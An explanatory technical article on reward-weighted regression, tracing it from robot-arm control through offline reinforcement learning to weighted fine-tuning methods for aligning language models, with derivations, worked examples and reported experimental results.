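# What reward-weighted regression on robots teaches about aligning language models from fixed datasets

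## Learning from a fixed set of scored behaviour

Reward-weighted regression (RWR) trains a decision-making system to imitate recorded behaviour, giving more weight to examples that earned more reward. Peters and Schaal (2007) developed it in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* to teach simulated robot arms to move the hand along a desired path. It later became a standard tool of offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored data alone. Several forms of it are now used to align language models, which means training them to steer their answers towards what people judge helpful, honest and safe. Roboticists ran into several limits of learning this way, and it is not obvious which of them also apply when the system produces text instead of motor commands.

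### Policies, rewards and imitation

A *policy* is a rule, today usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each possible action in a given situation. For a robot arm, the situation is the angles and speeds of its joints and the desired motion of its hand, and the action is a set of motor commands. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a response. The model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. One can therefore also treat each token as an action and everything written so far as the situation, as *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does.

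A *reward* is a number that measures how good an action was. In a task with many steps, the goal is to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards, often with later ones discounted. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) gives the standard definitions based on the return. The value V(s) is the average return that a policy earns from situation s onward. The action value Q(s, a) is the average return when the first action is a and the policy chooses the rest. The *advantage* is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). If a model's responses to a hard prompt have an average reward of 6, a response with a reward of 8 has an advantage of +2. On an easy prompt where the average is 9, a response with the same reward of 8 has an advantage of −1.

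Plain imitation ignores reward. Someone records what a demonstrator did in each situation, and training raises the probability that the policy gives to the recorded actions. Roboticists call this behaviour cloning, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents as ordinary supervised learning on pairs of situation and action. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is the same procedure with prompts and written answers, as *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) makes explicit. Both minimise the average of −log π(a|s) over the dataset, where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action a in situation s. They weight every example equally, including the clumsy ones, whereas reward-weighted regression (RWR) multiplies each example's term by a weight that rises with its reward.

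The name *data policy* covers whatever produced the recorded behaviour: a person, an earlier controller, another model.

### Rewards from human preferences

Peters and Schaal could write their reward as a formula that penalises commands for differing from a resting command while the hand still makes the required motion. Nobody has such a formula for a good answer to an open question. But people can compare answers, and Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Developers therefore collect *preference pairs*, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a judgment of which response is better. The preferred response may still be wrong, since it only has to be better than the other one.

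A *reward model* turns these comparisons into scores. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response together. Training rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a judge prefers response 1 to response 2 is

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of preference and a gap of 2 to 88%. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

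The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, as Lambert points out. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A score of 3 may therefore not mean the same quality on one prompt as on another, which is a problem for any method that weights examples by raw score across a whole dataset. Some language tasks avoid this problem because a program can check the result, such as a mathematical answer or a piece of code.

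A reward model is also only an estimate, and a policy that moves far from the training data to raise its score may produce high-scoring responses that people dislike. The usual remedy is to penalise distance from the *reference model*, the model that training starts from, as measured by KL divergence. For a given prompt x, this is the average of ln(π(y|x) / ref(y|x)) over responses y drawn from the policy π in training, where ref is the reference model. If the reference model gives two answers 50% each and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 ln(1.8) + 0.1 ln(0.2), or about 0.37 nats. Training then maximises average reward minus β times the divergence, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model.

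The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and in the same example it is about 0.51 nats when measured from the reference model's side. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) explains that the penalty described above requires fresh responses from the model in training, while the opposite direction requires only responses from the reference model. A method that never samples from the model in training therefore cannot compute the penalty directly.

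### Offline learning and on-policy learning

In offline learning, the dataset is complete before training begins. In on-policy learning, the policy being trained acts, receives rewards for its own behaviour, changes, and acts again. Much of reinforcement learning falls in between, reusing old records while collecting new ones. Zhao and colleagues separate two easily confused questions: whether collection continues during training (online) or not (offline), and whether the behaviour comes from the current policy (on-policy) or from elsewhere (off-policy). A developer who keeps buying new answers from human writers during training is collecting data online, but the data is off-policy because the current policy didn't produce it. Lambert adds that people who work with preference data use "on-policy" more loosely, for responses from the same family of models.

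Offline learning is attractive when trials are slow, expensive or dangerous, as on a physical robot. But an offline learner that overrates an action cannot discover the error by trying it, as an online learner would, and its new policy may lead to situations that the dataset does not contain. A similar mismatch occurs with language models, because offline responses often come from stronger models. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) observes that the policy then trains on responses it is unlikely to generate itself.

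According to Prudencio and colleagues, a learner can do better than imitate a fixed dataset in two ways that matter for weighted methods. It can filter a mixed dataset, keeping the good behaviour and dropping the bad, although good behaviour is hard to tell from lucky behaviour when outcomes depend partly on chance. It can also stitch, joining the good beginning of one recorded attempt to the good ending of another.

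In the original robot work, Peters and Schaal collected new data during training rather than learning from a fixed dataset. They gathered initial data from random movements, which they called motor babbling, and then let the controller learn on-policy from its own commands, with random noise in the actuators as exploration. They also described a variant for offline data, but only for pre-training the initial policy. Evidence on what RWR does with a fixed dataset therefore has to come from later work.

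### Two meanings of "fixed dataset"

In robotics, a fixed dataset means that the robot runs no more trials. The term has two meanings for language models, and results about one do not necessarily apply to the other.

Under *fixed responses*, training uses only the responses already in the dataset. Supervised fine-tuning works this way, as does direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Under *fixed judgments*, people make no new judgments, but the model being trained keeps writing new responses, which a reward model scores. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually works this way, and InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, is the classic example. According to Lambert, its developers trained a reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, then used it for reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts.

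Fitting a reward model and then training on new responses usually works better than training directly on the fixed dataset. In theory, the two routes should do equally well. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that they reach the same optimum if optimisation is exact and the policies and reward models can represent the same set of reward functions. The paper also points out that a reward model can only lose information about the judgments it learned from, and that a model's own samples contain no new information about what people prefer. The best-supported explanation it finds for the practical gap is that, for many tasks, judging an answer is simpler to learn than writing one. Fitting the reward model first then narrows the search to policies that score well under a simple reward model.

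In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) compared offline and iterative DPO under tight control. They relabelled a public set of preference pairs using a large reward model in place of a human judge, then trained two small models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Offline DPO used only the recorded pairs. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds on new responses, ranked by a preference model fitted to those same pairs, and performed better at both sizes. The new responses probably helped, but so did the separate preference model. On generated responses, its preferences matched the reward model's more often than those implied by the DPO-trained model did. When the researchers used its probabilities to train on the recorded pairs alone, the results were comparable to iterative DPO and took about 42% less training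 time.

A learned reward and new responses can be used separately. For example, a developer can fit a reward model and use it only to score existing responses. RWR on a stored dataset counts as learning from fixed responses, whatever the source of the scores.

### Robots and language models side by side

Lambert compares standard reinforcement learning point by point with its language-model version. The table below makes the same kind of comparison between Peters and Schaal's robot arms and a chat model that learns from preferences.

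| Part of the problem | Robot arm, 2007 | Language model, today |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Joint angles and speeds, desired hand motion | Prompt, or prompt plus the tokens so far |
| Action | Motor command, a list of continuous numbers | Whole response, or next token |
| Reward | A formula applied to measured quantities | Reward-model score, or an automatic check |
| Effect of an action | Physics, which the learner does not know in advance | The token joins the text |
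| Cost of a new trial | Robot time, wear and possible damage | Computing time; a new human judgment costs far more |
| Starting policy | Fitted to random movements | Pretrained on a very large body of text |

The cost row shows why both meanings of "fixed dataset" are in use. The simulated arm with three joints needed about two hours of real-time training, and the one with seven joints needed about six. Training a physical arm would occupy the hardware for all of that time. Generating another response from a language model costs very little, but human judgment is scarce. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for preference data, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, costs roughly $500,000.

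The starting policy may matter most. A controller fitted to random movements has learned only what those movements covered. A pretrained language model already gives some probability to sensible responses that no alignment dataset contains, so it can still respond well where the dataset has gaps. But training can also damage what the model learned in pretraining, which is why the KL penalty is routine for language models.

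### One decision or many

When a reward model scores a finished response once, and the response doesn't affect the next prompt, the problem has a single step and is called a contextual bandit. Action value then equals reward, and the advantage of a response is its score minus the average score of the policy's responses to that prompt. In Peters and Schaal's 2007 robot problem, each motor command likewise earned its reward immediately, and they treated the distribution of situations as fixed, so their method is closer in this respect to a chat model than to most later robotics.

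Most robot tasks are sequences of actions. When a robot opens a drawer and takes out a cup, each movement changes its situation, and the reward may come only at the end, so the learner has to work out which movements contributed to it. The dataset also contains only the situations that the data policy reached, and a policy that acts differently soon reaches others. A language model that works as an agent over many turns has the same problems, because tool results and user replies depend on its earlier actions but are not under its control.

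Song and colleagues defend treating a response as a single step, even though every token changes what comes next. They argue that nothing outside the model intervenes, so the next situation is always the old text plus the chosen token. This settles how to score a response, but long responses are still hard to produce. In use, the model continues from its own tokens rather than those in the dataset, and Zhao and colleagues note that a small local change can take a long piece of reasoning in a quite different direction.

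Text also differs from robot motion in that a robot can reach the same position by many paths, and stitching depends on these shared positions. Once two responses to the same prompt differ by a single token, their prefixes never match exactly again. A model also cannot ordinarily take a token back, so Swamy and colleagues doubt that the usual argument for on-policy practice, that the learner sees its mistakes and learns to recover from them, applies to text without further justification.

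### Three suspected limits

RWR can only change the emphasis among recorded actions, so it has no good action to favour in situations where the data contain none. The temperature sets how steeply the weights rise with reward, and there may be little room between settings that amount to plain imitation and settings that make the policy depend on a handful of examples. Imitation may also limit how good the policy can become. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models by reinforcement learning, puts the limit for plain imitation at the demonstrator's own level, and it is uncertain how far weighting can raise a policy above that.

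## How reward-weighted regression works on robots

### Many commands for one movement

Many robot arms have more joints than a task needs, so different combinations of motor commands can move the hand in the same way. Engineers can calculate a suitable combination from a model of the arm's masses, geometry and forces, but according to Peters and Schaal, small errors in that model can make the whole control system unstable. They wanted the arm to learn its commands from experience instead.

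Peters, Schaal and others had already shown that many standard control formulas solve one optimisation problem: among all commands that give the hand the desired acceleration, choose the one closest to a resting command a₀. This suggested a reward,

r(a) = −(a − a₀)ᵀ N (a − a₀),

where the matrix N sets how heavily each motor counts. This makes control a one-step problem.

This formula contains nothing about the hand, so something else has to make the hand go where it should. Peters and Schaal measured the acceleration each command produced and treated it as the desired one. Every recorded command was therefore a correct way to produce some desired acceleration, and the reward only had to favor commands that took less effort.

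### The algorithm step by step

Reward-weighted regression looks for a policy that gives high probability to well-rewarded commands. It aims to maximise the sum of π(aᵢ|sᵢ)uᵢ over a set of recorded examples, where uᵢ is the transformed reward of example i.

The transformation comes first because the derivation treats rewards as if they were probabilities, which cannot be negative. Peters and Schaal adapted this derivation from a 1997 paper by Dayan and Hinton. They transformed rewards with the exponential τ exp(−τr), where r is a positive cost, so a larger τ favours the lowest-cost commands more sharply. Apart from a constant factor, this is exp(reward/β) with the temperature β equal to 1/τ. Their algorithm also adjusts τ during training.

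The next step replaces the sum with something easier to maximise. Jensen's inequality says that the logarithm of a weighted average is at least as large as the weighted average of the logarithms. For any positive weights qᵢ that add up to 1, it follows that

log Σᵢ π(aᵢ|sᵢ) uᵢ ≥ Σᵢ qᵢ [log π(aᵢ|sᵢ) + log uᵢ − log qᵢ].

On the right-hand side, each example contributes its log-probability, as in ordinary imitation. The two sides are equal when qᵢ is proportional to uᵢ times the current policy's probability of the action. If the examples came from the current policy, its likely actions already appear more often in the data, so the weight doesn't need the probability factor and is the example's share of the total transformed reward, uᵢ / Σⱼ uⱼ.

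With the weights fixed, the learner looks for the policy that maximises Σᵢ qᵢ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ). This is weighted imitation. Peters and Schaal used policies whose commands follow a bell curve around a linear function of the situation, and for these the answer is a weighted least-squares fit,

θ = (ΦᵀWΦ)⁻¹ ΦᵀWY.

Here θ contains the policy's parameters, Φ the features of the recorded situations, and Y the recorded commands, while W is a diagonal matrix of the weights. Suppose an arm tried commands of 2, 3 and 6 units in the same situation, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The new policy centres on 2.7, whereas plain imitation would centre on about 3.7. Averages like this can be invalid when quite different commands solve the same task, so Peters and Schaal fitted a separate controller in each small region of the arm's positions and speeds.

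The arm then runs the new policy, records new examples, and repeats the cycle. Since the two sides of the inequality were equal at the old policy, a policy that raises the right-hand side must also raise the left-hand side. Statisticians call this kind of alternation expectation–maximisation (EM). Unlike gradient methods, it needs no hand-tuned step size.

### What the arms learned

After two hours of training, the simulated three-joint arm could trace a figure of eight accurately, and its motor commands were almost identical to the calculated optimum.

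The seven-joint arm, modelled on a Sarcos arm, followed the path almost as well after six hours of training, but its commands were not as close to the optimum. Peters and Schaal thought it probably needed more training and more careful tuning, because a seven-joint arm has many more situations and commands to learn. The gap is easy to miss if one looks only at the hand, because an arm can follow the right path while using its motors wastefully. The reward was meant to improve the choice among commands. The experiments compared the learned commands with the analytic solution, not with those of another learning method. Work on the physical arm was still in progress.

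Peters and Schaal built a method that keeps collecting data because they wanted to smoothly improve a controller already in use. They considered gradient methods too slow for learning while the robot runs, and random search too erratic to be safe on hardware. Their weights also depend on each batch coming from the current policy. With a fixed dataset, each batch comes from the policy that generated the data, so the same fit has a different meaning.

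### The formula behind the weights

That meaning comes from a problem that at first looks unrelated: earn as much reward as possible without moving far from the data policy. Write μ(a) for the data policy's probability of action a in some situation. The new policy π should maximise

Σₐ π(a) r(a) − β Σₐ π(a) ln(π(a)/μ(a)),

which is the same penalised objective that keeps a language model close to its reference model, with the data policy in that role. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another must gain exactly as much reward as it costs in extra penalty. Setting the derivatives to zero, with the probabilities required to add up to 1, therefore makes r(a) − β ln(π(a)/μ(a)) the same for every action. Solving for π gives

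π*(a) = μ(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of μ(a) exp(r(a)/β) over all actions and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, reach a formula of this form by putting a limit on the divergence instead of a penalty. In their derivation β is the multiplier that enforces the limit, though in practice they simply fix its value.

A robot's dataset contains samples from μ and not μ itself, and a neural network can usually only approximate π*. The remaining task is to fit a network π_θ to π* using those samples. Minimising the divergence of π_θ from π*, measured from the side of π*, amounts to maximising

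Σₐ π*(a) log π_θ(a) = (1/Z) Σₐ μ(a) exp(r(a)/β) log π_θ(a).

The right-hand side is an average over actions drawn from the data policy. One can estimate it from the dataset by multiplying each example's log-probability by exp(reward/β) and averaging, which is weighted imitation again. In *AWAC*, Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020) point out that measuring the divergence in the other direction would require a separate model of the data policy, which is hard to keep accurate when new data arrive.

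Here is the formula applied to a single situation with β = 1.

| Action | Data probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.53 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 22,026 | 0 |

The average reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35. The divergence from the data policy is about 0.32 nats, so the objective, reward minus penalty, is about 1.03. Always choosing C would earn a reward of 2, but its divergence is ln 5, or 1.61 nats, so its objective is only 0.39, lower than the 0.70 from leaving the data policy unchanged.

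Action D is by far the best, but its probability stays at zero because multiplying zero by any weight gives zero. If the data policy had chosen D once in a thousand times, the formula would raise its probability to about 89%. But a dataset of a few hundred examples might well contain no examples of D, so weighted imitation could not learn to choose it.

When there are many situations, each has its own Z, but the usual training objective leaves out the factor 1/Z. Suppose a second situation has the same actions, each with 3 more units of reward. The ideal policy there is the same, but every example weighs about 20 times as much. A policy with unlimited flexibility would still fit both situations, but a real network's flexibility is limited, so it will fit the higher-reward situation more closely at the expense of the other.

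### From rewards to learned values

In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) express the whole family of methods as maximising the average of f(Q(s, a)) log π(a|s), where Q(s, a) is the action value and f is a function that makes the weights positive. Over the years, researchers changed f, the way they estimated how good an action was, and the kind of data they used.

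Dayan and Hinton dealt with immediate rewards and used the reward itself as the weight. Peters and Schaal kept the immediate rewards, added the exponential and applied the method to continuous motor commands. Kober and Peters (2010), in *Policy search for motor primitives in robotics*, extended it to whole movements, where the reward may come only at the end. On two basic movement tasks, the direct extension did worse than all four other methods they tested.

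Part of the trouble was exploration, because adding fresh noise to the command at every time step makes a robot jerk, strains the hardware, and partly averages out before it has any useful effect. Kober and Peters's own method, PoWER (Policy Learning by Weighting Exploration with the Returns), instead varies the parameters that shape the movement and weights each variation by the return that followed. They tried it on a real seven-joint arm that had to swing a ball on a string into a cup. A person guided the arm through the movement once, but the arm's imitation missed the cup by several centimetres. The ball first went in after 42 to 45 trials, and after 100 the arm succeeded every time. PoWER outperformed the other methods in most of their comparisons, but it too depended on new trials.

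The next change was to replace the return with the advantage, which removes most of the distortion from the missing Z. Neumann and Peters used advantage weights in 2008, and MARWIL (monotonic advantage re-weighted imitation learning, 2018) combined them with imitation by neural networks. MARWIL calculates the advantage by subtracting a learned estimate of the situation's value from the return that followed the action. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), by Peng and colleagues, uses the same kind of weight, exp(advantage/β), and also keeps examples from earlier policies, whereas standard RWR discards its data after each update.

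In Peng and colleagues' tests on simulated bodies, a four-legged "ant" scored 181 with their implementation of RWR and 5,067 with AWR, and a two-legged walker scored 406 with RWR and 5,813 with AWR. The gap was much smaller on a lunar-lander game, where RWR scored 185 and AWR scored 229. A simulated dog learned to trot equally well with either method, but a humanoid learned a cartwheel only with AWR. When they removed one component of AWR at a time, the stored examples and the subtracted value mattered most. AWR can also learn from a fixed dataset without modification, by treating the dataset as the store.

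But an observed return mixes the quality of an action with luck. *Critic Regularized Regression* (Wang, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two slot machines. One pays 0 or 1 with equal chance, the other always pays 0.9, and two thirds of the recorded plays are on the first. The second machine is clearly better because it pays more on average. Yet weights based on individual payouts favour the first at every temperature β, because its winning plays pay more than the second ever does. Weights based on each machine's average payout favour the second when β is below about 0.58.

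Such averages come from a *critic*, a network that estimates action values, usually by adding the immediate reward to its own estimate for the next situation. AWAC (advantage weighted actor-critic) uses a critic for the policy being trained, so it can reuse old data without relying on the returns of the policies that produced that data. Nair and colleagues, who developed AWAC, tested it on three real robots: a three-fingered claw that turned a valve, an arm that opened a drawer, and a four-fingered hand that repositioned an object. For the drawer, they had 10 demonstrations and 500 further attempts by an imitation-trained policy. After offline training alone, AWAC did about as well as the best alternative on each robot. It then improved steadily with new trials, while the other methods improved slowly or not at all.

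Critic-regularized regression appeared at about the same time, and its exponential version is equivalent to AWAC's update. Wang and colleagues designed it for purely offline use and also tried a simpler binary weight, which is 1 if the critic rates the recorded action above the policy's own and 0 otherwise. The binary weight scored higher on a pole swing-up task (860 to 664), but the exponential weight scored higher on a running humanoid (586 to 412).

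Adding a critic brings back a risk that weighted imitation had avoided. To estimate the value of the next situation, the critic has to rate the action that the new policy would take there, which the dataset may not contain. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) avoids this by training the value estimate V(s) only on recorded actions, using a lopsided squared error that penalises underestimates more than overestimates. The resulting estimate is called an expectile.

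In the three-action example above, equal penalties for underestimates and overestimates make V the ordinary average, 0.70. If underestimates count nine times as much as overestimates, V rises to 1.50, and at 99 times as much it reaches about 1.94. As the ratio grows, V approaches 2, the reward of the best recorded action, and action D never enters the calculation. A separate network for Q averages over chance outcomes, so that a lucky transition is not mistaken for a good action. The method uses exponential weights only when it fits the policy, which it does by AWR. Kostrikov and colleagues write the weight as exp(β × advantage), so their β is the inverse of the temperature.

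This division of labour has lasted. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches implicit Q-learning with advantage-weighted regression as its last step, and *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) builds a new kind of offline policy on implicit Q-learning's value and advantage estimates. With better value estimates, the method can identify the best recorded actions more reliably, but its last step still only imitates recorded actions.

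### When the method reaches the best policy

EM-style updates improve a policy step by step, but that does not guarantee that the steps lead to the best policy. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, proved that they do under certain conditions. The version they analyse multiplies each action's probability by its value relative to the average,

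πₙ₊₁(a|s) = πₙ(a|s) Qₙ(s, a) / Vₙ(s),

where Qₙ and Vₙ are the values under the current policy πₙ. The new policy is strictly better in any situation where the current policy's actions differ in value.

The proof assumes that every reward is positive and that the starting policy gives every action some probability. In each round, the learner must have the exact values for its current policy, which in practice requires fresh data. The policy must also match the target distribution exactly, so the proof does not cover the approximations of a neural network. The weights must be proportional to the return rather than to its exponential.

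That last condition contradicts a claim in the 2007 paper. Peters and Schaal required the reward transformation to leave the best solution unchanged, and thought that any steadily increasing function with a fixed total would do this. Štrupl and colleagues show that such a function may change the best solution. In the slot machine example, for β below about 0.14, the exponential of the gamble's payout is larger on average than that of a guaranteed 0.9, so the method would settle on the gamble even with unlimited fresh data.

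A drawback of proportional weights is that they depend on where zero lies on the reward scale. Adding 100 to every reward in the three-action example would leave the exponential result unchanged, but it would make the proportional weights nearly equal, so each round would barely improve the policy.

A fixed dataset violates the conditions in several ways. A finite set of examples cannot include every action, especially when actions are continuous motor commands. After the first update, the recorded returns measure the policy that collected the data, not the current one. Without new data, further updates change nothing, because fitting the same examples with the same weights gives the same policy.

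In a one-step problem with known rewards, lowering the temperature can imitate further rounds. Two rounds at β = 1 with fresh data give the same policy as a single round at β = 0.5, and both bring the average reward to about 1.76 in the three-action example. But the single round lacks the second batch of examples, in which good but rare actions would appear more often. Štrupl and colleagues leave learning from old data to future work, so their theorem neither guarantees success on fixed datasets nor proves failure.

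Weighting may not even improve on the policy behind the data when a dataset has several sources. Eysenbach and colleagues study robots that learn many tasks from pooled attempts, each labelled afterwards with whatever it achieved. They show that the procedure in effect averages the policies for the different tasks before reweighting the result. In their two-task example, the averaging reduces reward by more than the reweighting increases it, so the final policies get about 13% less reward than the ones that produced the data.

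### Robots that take instructions in 2026

Researchers now use the same weights to train vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce motor commands. Developers usually adapt such a model to new tasks by plain imitation of demonstrations. *OGPO* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from two existing models, π0 and π0.5, and adds advantage weights without collecting any new robot trials during training.

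Most of the work goes into producing a reward. Gao and colleagues cut each recording wherever the gripper opens or closes, since this usually marks the end of a stage such as grasping or placing. All stages in successful recordings count as completed, and a separate vision-language model judges whether each stage in the failed ones was completed. A completed stage earns reward as it progresses and a bonus at the end, while an uncompleted stage brings a penalty. A value network learns from these rewards. Each recorded action is weighted by exp(advantage/β), with β = 1 and a ceiling of 20. This weight multiplies whatever imitation loss the model already uses, so the model's structure doesn't have to change.

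On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 77.1% of attempts after learning to imitate a limited number of demonstrations. The new method raised this to 97.1%, about the same as imitating the full set of demonstrations (96.85%) and just below online reinforcement learning (98.0%). Most of the gain came from long tasks, where success rose from 43.9% to 93.2%. On MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark, π0 improved from 50.8% to 81.0%, compared with 85.8% for online reinforcement learning.

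The weights probably don't account for all of the improvement over plain imitation of successful demonstrations, because training also used failed attempts and another model's judgments. Gao and colleagues found that performance dropped clearly without the weighted term, but it also dropped without the plain imitation term they had kept alongside it. On one group of LIBERO tasks, a mixture of 60% weighted and 40% plain imitation succeeded 92.3% of the time, compared with 79.6% for a mixture of 90% weighted and 10% plain imitation.

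Gao and colleagues also briefly reversed the gripper's commands in the middle of a task. The model recovered and finished in 87.7% of attempts, compared with 76.8% after plain imitation of the full set. With a changed camera angle, however, success fell slightly, from 62.8% to 61.5%. They expect the quality of the recorded data to limit how well the method can recover from situations far outside the demonstrations.

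## The same weighting in language model training

Weighted imitation needs only the probability that the policy gives to each recorded action, which is easy to compute for a language model. For N recorded prompts xᵢ with responses yᵢ, training minimises

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ log π_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight of example i. Every token gets the weight of the whole response. If one wrong step ruins a long solution, the correct steps around it lose just as much weight.

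### One loss, several methods

Several ways of training language models differ only in the weight they give each response. Here r is the reward of a response, and V(x) is the average reward of responses to prompt x.

| Method | Weight |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on the best responses | 1 if r passes a threshold, otherwise 0 |
| Reward-weighted fine-tuning | r |
| Reward-weighted regression, exponential form | exp(r/β) |
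| Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) | exp((r − V(x))/β) |

Fine-tuning on the best responses has many names. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, list STaR, RAFT, ReST and the rejection sampling used to train Llama 2 among the examples. Typically the model generates several responses, a checker or reward model scores them, and the model trains on those that pass. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) runs this cycle only once and classes it as offline reinforcement learning.

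REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm in reinforcement learning, raises the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that when rewards are 0 or 1, the REINFORCE update points in the same direction as fine-tuning on the valid responses. If 200 of 1,000 responses are valid, the REINFORCE step is a fifth as long. This holds only for responses from the current model, so fine-tuning on a stored set matches the direction of the REINFORCE update only at the start of training, before the model changes.

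Weighting by r keeps the differences between passing responses that a threshold would treat alike. Wang, Chen and colleagues show that training with raw reward weights moves the model towards the data distribution multiplied by reward and rescaled to add up to 1. In the earlier example, the data policy chose actions A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards were 0, 1 and 2. The target probabilities are therefore 0, 0.43 and 0.57, which raise the average reward from 0.70 to 1.57. Wang, Chen and colleagues also prove that training eventually reaches the best policy, but their proof relies on fresh samples, as does the one by Štrupl and colleagues.

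### Reward-weighted fine-tuning in full

Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, derive the weight r from the goal of earning as much reward as possible. They want to raise the average reward of the policy π, but their data come from another policy, μ. Reweighting each recorded response by u = π(y|x)/μ(y|x) corrects for the difference:

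average of r under π = average of u·r under μ.

These ratios can become enormous, so they replace u with something smaller. For any positive u, u ≥ 1 + log u, with equality only at u = 1. If rewards are never negative, it follows that

average of r under π ≥ average of r·log π(y|x) under μ + C,

where C collects the terms that don't depend on π. Maximising the right-hand side is weighted imitation with weight r. In a conversation, the same derivation covers all of the model's turns. The probabilities of the user's replies drop out because the policy doesn't affect them.

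As with Peters and Schaal's bound, the two sides are equal at the data policy, so any policy that raises the right-hand side improves on the data policy, at least if the averages are exact and not estimated from a limited sample.

The bound becomes loose as the policy moves away from the data. At u = 2 the replacement is 1.69, but at u = 10 it is only 3.30. Long responses make this worse, because u is a product over tokens. If training makes each token of a 200-token response just 2% more probable, u is about 52 and its replacement about 5. A loose bound can fail to identify the best policy. In the three-action example, the best policy always chooses C and earns a reward of 2, but its bound is minus infinity because it gives zero probability to B, which has a positive reward.

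Mukherjee and colleagues call this method ReFit. A second version, SWiFt, samples several responses to each prompt and standardises their rewards by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Standardising was originally meant to reduce the noise in updates when all rewards are large and similar, say between 9 and 10.

Standardising also changes what the model learns. Each response is now weighted relative to other responses to the same prompt, and the overall size of the differences no longer matters. Three responses with rewards of 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72 get weights of −1, 0 and 1, the same as three with rewards of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If the reward model's errors are larger than 0.01, the first set of weights is mostly noise.

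The negative weights also break the derivation, which needed rewards of at least zero. Mukherjee and colleagues can still bound the gap between the two objectives, but the bound depends on the largest value of u and may be very large. The practical danger, according to *RLHF in an SFT Way* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), is that a negative weight leaves the loss with no minimum, because the loss keeps falling as the model makes the response less probable. Dropping the negative examples avoids this, but according to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), it also keeps the model closer to the data policy and limits how much it can improve before it needs new samples.

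### The clarifying-question experiments

Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with six datasets. Four contain multiple-choice questions (ARC, MMLU, OpenBookQA and SciQA), the tasks in CoSQL are to write database queries, and MathDial comes from mathematics tutoring. They took 500 tasks from each, 400 of them for training, and recorded three conversations per task at different sampling temperatures. GPT-4o rated each conversation, and its overall rating served as the reward.

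The simulated user followed a script, asking for a solution, encouraging deeper thought, and then requesting a final answer. The user never supplied missing information, so this tested problem solving over several turns more than asking clarifying questions.

The baselines were the untrained model, two versions of fine-tuning on the highest-rated conversations (STaR-GATE, with and without distillation), and two versions of DPO. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers when the model was prompted for written reasoning as well as an answer.

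| Dataset | Untrained | STaR-GATE | DPO | ReFit | SWiFt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 37.7 | 69.9 | 64.7 | 78.9 | 79.9 |
| MMLU | 27.7 | 60.0 | 63.9 | 71.0 | 70.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 36.3 | 65.5 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 68.1 |
| SciQA | 49.6 | 81.9 | 79.2 | 91.6 | 92.5 |
| CoSQL | 20.0 | 61.7 | 51.7 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| MathDial | 0.0 | 4.7 | 14.7 | 8.7 | 19.3 |

Across these six tests and six more without written reasoning, SWiFt was the most accurate method in seven and among the best two in ten. Without written reasoning, its lead over STaR-GATE was smaller and sometimes disappeared. On ARC, STaR-GATE scored 79.7% and SWiFt 77.8%, a difference within the margin of error. On MathDial, DPO scored 21.0% and SWiFt 9.7%. ReFit usually came close to SWiFt. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this to the optimiser, which already adjusts to the scale of the updates.

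STaR-GATE is the most informative comparison because it used the same conversations as ReFit and differed mainly in the weights. The plain DPO baseline was trained on final answers without the conversation. No baseline imitated all the recorded conversations with equal weight, so we cannot tell how much of ReFit's gain came from weighting.

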